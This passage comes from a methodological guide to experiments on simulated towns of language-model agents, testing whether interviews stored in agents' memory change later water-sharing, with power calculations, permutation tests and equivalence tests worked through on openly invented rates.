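2. Load four copies and assign them at random to the four arms in the table below.
3. On day 1, interview every agent in three of the copies.
4. Let all four copies run to day 10 without further contact.
5. On day 10, have a scripted stranger ask each agent for water, in private and in the same words.
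6. Read from the log which agents gave water.
7. Repeat with other saved towns that have different residents.

The sharing rates in this table are invented:

| Arm | What happens on day 1 | Share on day 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interview | Nothing | 60% |
| Written | Questions about sharing water enter memory | 70% |
| Withheld | The same questions, after which the researcher removes every trace | 60% |
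| Written, unrelated topic | As many questions about marriage enter memory | 63% |

Each comparison between arms answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written and no interview | +10 | All the reactivity caused by the written interview |
| Withheld and no interview | 0 | Whether removing the interview worked |
| Written and withheld | +10 | The effect of leaving the interview in memory |
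| Unrelated and no interview | +3 | The effect of storing an interview on another subject |
| Written and unrelated | +7 | What asking about water adds |

If agents in the withheld arm behaved differently from uninterviewed ones, the researcher would look for an effect of the interview that the removal did not undo, such as a refreshed memory or a lost turn.

The unrelated interview could change sharing by displacing other memories, triggering a reflection earlier, or making agents suspect that someone is studying them. Martorell and Bianchi give another reason to include it, since their question about response length moved the models' internal states as much as a question about feelings did. The agents' software should rate the interview's topic about as important as water. If it rates every answer about music as trivial, for example, retrieval will rarely select those answers, and the arm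 will understate the effect of an unrelated interview.

The researcher should assign whole towns, not individual agents, to the interview or no-interview condition, because interviewed agents can influence their neighbours. An extra arm in which only half the residents of a town are interviewed would measure that influence. Any difference between the uninterviewed half and the residents of a town with no interviews must come from the influence of the interviewed agents.

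The order of the runs also matters because a company may update its model during the study. If all the uninterviewed towns ran first, the update would look like an effect of interviewing. Hagar's software can run trials in random order for this reason. It also records the full prompt sent to the model and the version of the model that replied.

### Reading the outcome from the log

A scripted stranger gives every surviving agent the same chance to share. Without one, interviewed agents might meet more strangers, perhaps by looking for people to help, and the number of gifts would then depend on both how willing they were to share and how often they had the chance. The researcher should decide in advance how much water counts as sharing and how to treat agents that die before day 10. Reporting deaths separately would show whether the interview affected survival.

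The saved prompts show how often agents retrieved the interview when making the day-10 decision. The main comparison should include every agent in both arms, as the German unemployment study included everyone selected for its survey, because the agents that retrieved the interview may differ from the rest. For example, an agent with many recent memories of quarrels over water may fail to retrieve its promise, and might have refused the stranger anyway.

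If the interview reached half of the decisions and could not affect the others, a 10-point average effect would mean an average effect of about 20 points on the decisions it reached. That calculation fails if the interview influenced the other half through a reflection.

Researchers can measure agents' attitudes by questioning temporary copies and then discarding them. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) put 46,240 probes about trust, cooperation and similar attitudes to such copies. Saving the same probes in the agents' own memories in a random half of the runs would test whether writing interviews into memory affects the agents.

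### Separating commitment from its rivals

To isolate the effect of commitment, the researcher can interview copies of the agents once and store their answers differently in different runs, keeping the wording as close as possible. Following the comparisons set out earlier, the stored record presents the answer as the agent's own, as a neighbour's, as given on orders, or as later taken back.

A generous neighbour also sets an example, which is a weakness of the neighbour's version. A version with no named speaker avoids this. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) uses a similar device in group discussions, showing agents the previous round's responses without marking which was their own, to keep them from anchoring on their earlier answers. In the dry town, the difference between the owned and unmarked versions would estimate how much ownership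 adds.

The researcher could assign the answers to agents at random. Simply comparing agents that said "yes" with agents that said "no" would not show the effect of the answers, because generous agents are more likely to say "yes". *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) proposes shuffling the beliefs shown to agents in a game of Werewolf, which keeps the format of the prompt but scrambles its content. It also proposes a baseline whose prompt has no section for beliefs, because even an empty section may affect play. In the dry town, shuffling would give each agent another resident's answers as its own. If sharing changed by the same amount whatever the answers said, their content would not be the cause.

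Planted answers may have less influence than real ones. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma abandoned planted wrong answers much more often than its own. A test of commitment should therefore mainly use agents that actually said "yes" and change only the label on that answer between runs. The researcher can keep the groups comparable by selecting these agents from the copies' answers before assigning any labels.

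### Varying the number of interviews and the delay

A study could vary the number of interviews (one, three or six) and the time between the last interview and the stranger's arrival (one, three or nine days). The stranger should always arrive on day 10, because if the researcher varied the delay by changing the arrival date, a longer delay would also mean a worse drought.

Moving the interview can change the answers, because an agent that would promise to share on day 1 might refuse on day 9. The researcher can vary only the delay by storing the same day-1 answers on day 1, 7 or 9. The unrelated interviews should follow the same timetable, or the researcher can't separate the effect of repeating a question from the effect of having more text in memory.

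Three interview counts and three delays make nine combinations, so the study needs 99 runs to have 11 of each. Each interview count and each delay then has 33 runs, which is enough to see whether either matters on average, but not to say much about any single combination.

### Does the interview change the response to the drought?

All the arms so far go through the same drought, so they can't show whether the interview would have had the same effect in a town with plenty of water. The Solomon four-group design can. It takes its name from the psychologist Richard Solomon, who described it in 1949. Half the groups answer questions beforehand and half don't, and within each half, one group receives the treatment and the other doesn't. Here the treatment is the drought:

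| Invented sharing rates on day 10 | No drought | Drought | Apparent effect of the drought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interview | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| Written interview on day 1 | 86% | 70% | −16 |
| Effect of the interview | +6 | +10 | +4 |

A study with only the interviewed groups would find that drought reduces sharing by 16 points. Among uninterviewed agents, drought reduces sharing by 20 points. The 4-point difference is the interview's effect on how agents respond to drought, separate from the 6 points the interview adds to sharing when water is plentiful.

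Whether the interview changes the response to drought depends on the scale. In this example, the interview multiplies the odds of sharing by about 1.56 in both conditions, so it doesn't change the response to drought on the odds scale. A researcher who reports drift in percentage points still gets a biased figure, and should test on that scale whether the interview's effect differs between conditions.

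*Calibrating the Instrument* already has two of the four groups, since all its agents first answer questions, and then some receive a message and others don't. Its software adds each question to the agent's context but never writes the answer back, so the early questions shouldn't affect the later answers. Adding two groups that skip the early questions would test this.

The uninterviewed groups in Solomon's design have no starting measurement, so the design relies on random assignment to make them comparable with the others. In a simulation, forked interviews on day 0 can supply the missing measurement.

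### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Suppose one agent turns away a traveller on day 3. Its neighbours hear about it, decide that everyone is looking after their own, and most of them refuse the stranger on day 10. If that agent had shared, most of the town might have shared too. The 25 decisions on day 10 would then provide little more evidence than a single decision.

This is why SocCogEval counts each run as one observation. Counting the agents separately would make chance differences between towns look like strong evidence.

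With few runs, researchers often use an exact permutation test. If the interview had no effect, every way of assigning the labels "interviewed" and "uninterviewed" to the runs would have been equally likely. With six runs, there are 20 ways to label three as interviewed and three as uninterviewed. Suppose each interviewed town shared more than any uninterviewed one. Only this labeling and its reverse give a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three runs in each group, the p-value can't be lower, however many agents live in each town.

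With four runs in each group, there are 70 ways to divide the eight runs, so the lowest p-value a two-sided permutation test can give is 2/70, or 0.029, and only if the two groups' results don't overlap. If the runs come in matched pairs, the test can only swap labels within each pair, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six.

### How many runs the experiment needs

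Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 60% to 70%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If agents were independent, the number needed in each arm would be:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Agents in the same run are not independent, so the researcher multiplies this by the design effect:

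design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of agents per run, and *ρ* is the within-run correlation, which measures how much more alike two agents from the same run are than two from different runs. With 25 agents per run and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Each arm therefore needs 353 × 2.2, or about 777 agents, which means 32 runs per arm and 128 runs for all four arms.

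| Agents per run | Within-run correlation | Agents needed per arm | Runs needed per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0 | 353 | 15 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 777 | 32 |
| 25 | 0.129 | 1,446 | 58 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,218 | 25 |

The value 0.129 is the highest of four estimates in SocCogEval, and the lowest is −0.079. These estimates describe changes in personality scores among committees of eight, so they are only a rough guide to sharing in a town of 25. A pilot study would give a better figure. Doubling the town's population only reduces the number of runs needed from 32 to 25.

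Small effects take far more data to detect. In the earlier case where stored answers cut GPT-4o's drift rate from 1.9% to 0.9%, an experiment would need about 2,160 independent agents per arm. The study that reported the 1.9% rate had about 1,200.

### When matched copies reduce the number

Towns can differ in ways unrelated to interviews, such as how generous their residents are and how full their wells are at the start. If the researcher starts one run per arm from each saved town, comparing runs from the same town cancels these differences. If *r* is the correlation between the sharing rates of interviewed and uninterviewed copies across the saved towns, matching multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces 32 runs per arm to 16.

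Comparing copies of the same town reduces the number of runs needed, especially when the starting towns differ a lot and the choice comes soon after the interview. Over a longer period, chance events make the copies diverge. Park and colleagues avoided rerunning Smallville for each version of their agent because the runs would have diverged into different states, making them hard to compare. If every run starts from a single saved town, this comparison doesn't reduce the number of runs, because there are no differences between towns to cancel out, and the result would describe only that town.

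Researchers can delay the divergence by reusing model responses. *Ask WhAI* (2025) saves each response and returns it whenever the prompt, model version, randomness setting and message order are the same. Two copies of the dry town therefore behave identically until the interview alters a prompt, and every later difference results from the interview. However, one changed word can send an agent down another street, where it meets somebody new, and that meeting may increase sharing in one town and reduce it in another. Researchers still have to average over many towns to find out whether the interview has a consistent effect.

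Researchers can also match individual agents. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compares two versions of a memory system on copies of the same saved memory, and bases its statistical test on the questions that only one version answers correctly. Suppose 100 agents each live alone in a separate simulation, and each has an interviewed copy and an uninterviewed copy. Both copies share in 55 cases, neither does in 25, only the interviewed copy does in 15, and only the uninterviewed copy does in 5. The sharing rate is therefore 70% for interviewed copies and 60% for uninterviewed ones. An exact test on the 15 and the 5 gives a p-value of 0.04, while treating the copies as two unrelated groups of 100 gives about 0.14. In a shared town the agents influence each other, so the researcher has to compare the averages of whole runs instead.

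### How much identical copies differ

Before attributing a difference to an interview, a researcher needs to know how much two copies differ when nobody interviews either. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 hours in total, and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable by their criterion. The stable measures still varied in precision. The hourly chance that two agents in contact would fall silent averaged 0.565 across the ten worlds, with a standard deviation of 0.037, or 7% of the average. The chance that they would begin a lasting exchange averaged 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.009, or 21%. An experiment on the rarer outcome would need more runs to detect the same proportional change.

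These figures apply to one combination of model, personas and software. Alisch and colleagues found that some results did not carry over when they changed the model, so a researcher who switches models should measure the variation again.

In the dry town, the simplest way to measure how much copies differ without interviews is to add a second uninterviewed copy to each set. If the two uninterviewed copies typically differ by 8 points, a 10-point gap between one interviewed town and its uninterviewed copy is weak evidence that the interviews had an effect. The extra copies also test the analysis, which should find a significant difference between the two uninterviewed arms only about 5% of the time. Any store of reused responses has to be off for this comparison, or the uninterviewed copies will be identical by construction.

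Comparing twins can also detect changes that cancel out in an average. If 20% of agents act differently from their uninterviewed twin but 35% act differently from their interviewed copy, the interview is changing individual decisions, even if the overall sharing rate stays at 60%. Equal percentages would not show that the interview had no effect, because an agent that shares half the time will disagree with any independent copy half the time, whatever the interview did to that copy.

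### Showing that an effect is negligible

A small experiment can easily miss a large effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that interviews are harmless. An equivalence test can support the claim that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

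Suppose the margin is 5 points and the estimated effect is +1. With 32 runs per arm and no gain from matching, the interval extends about 6 points each way, from −5 to +7. The result is far from significant, but it can't exclude an effect of 6 points. With 145 runs per arm, the interval would run from about −2 to +4, and the researcher could call the effect negligible because the whole interval lies within the margin.

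| Margin | Runs per arm for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero |
| --- | --- |
| ±10 points | 37 |
| ±5 points | 145 |
| ±3 points | 402 |

These figures assume 25 agents per run, a within-run correlation of 0.05 and a sharing rate of 60%. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the size of the drift under study. An error of 5 points might be tolerable if the drought changes sharing by 20 points, but not if it changes sharing by 4.

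The comparison between the withheld and uninterviewed arms needs this test most, because removal works only if nothing of the interview remains. Comparing the agents' files before and after the interview is a first check that takes much less work.
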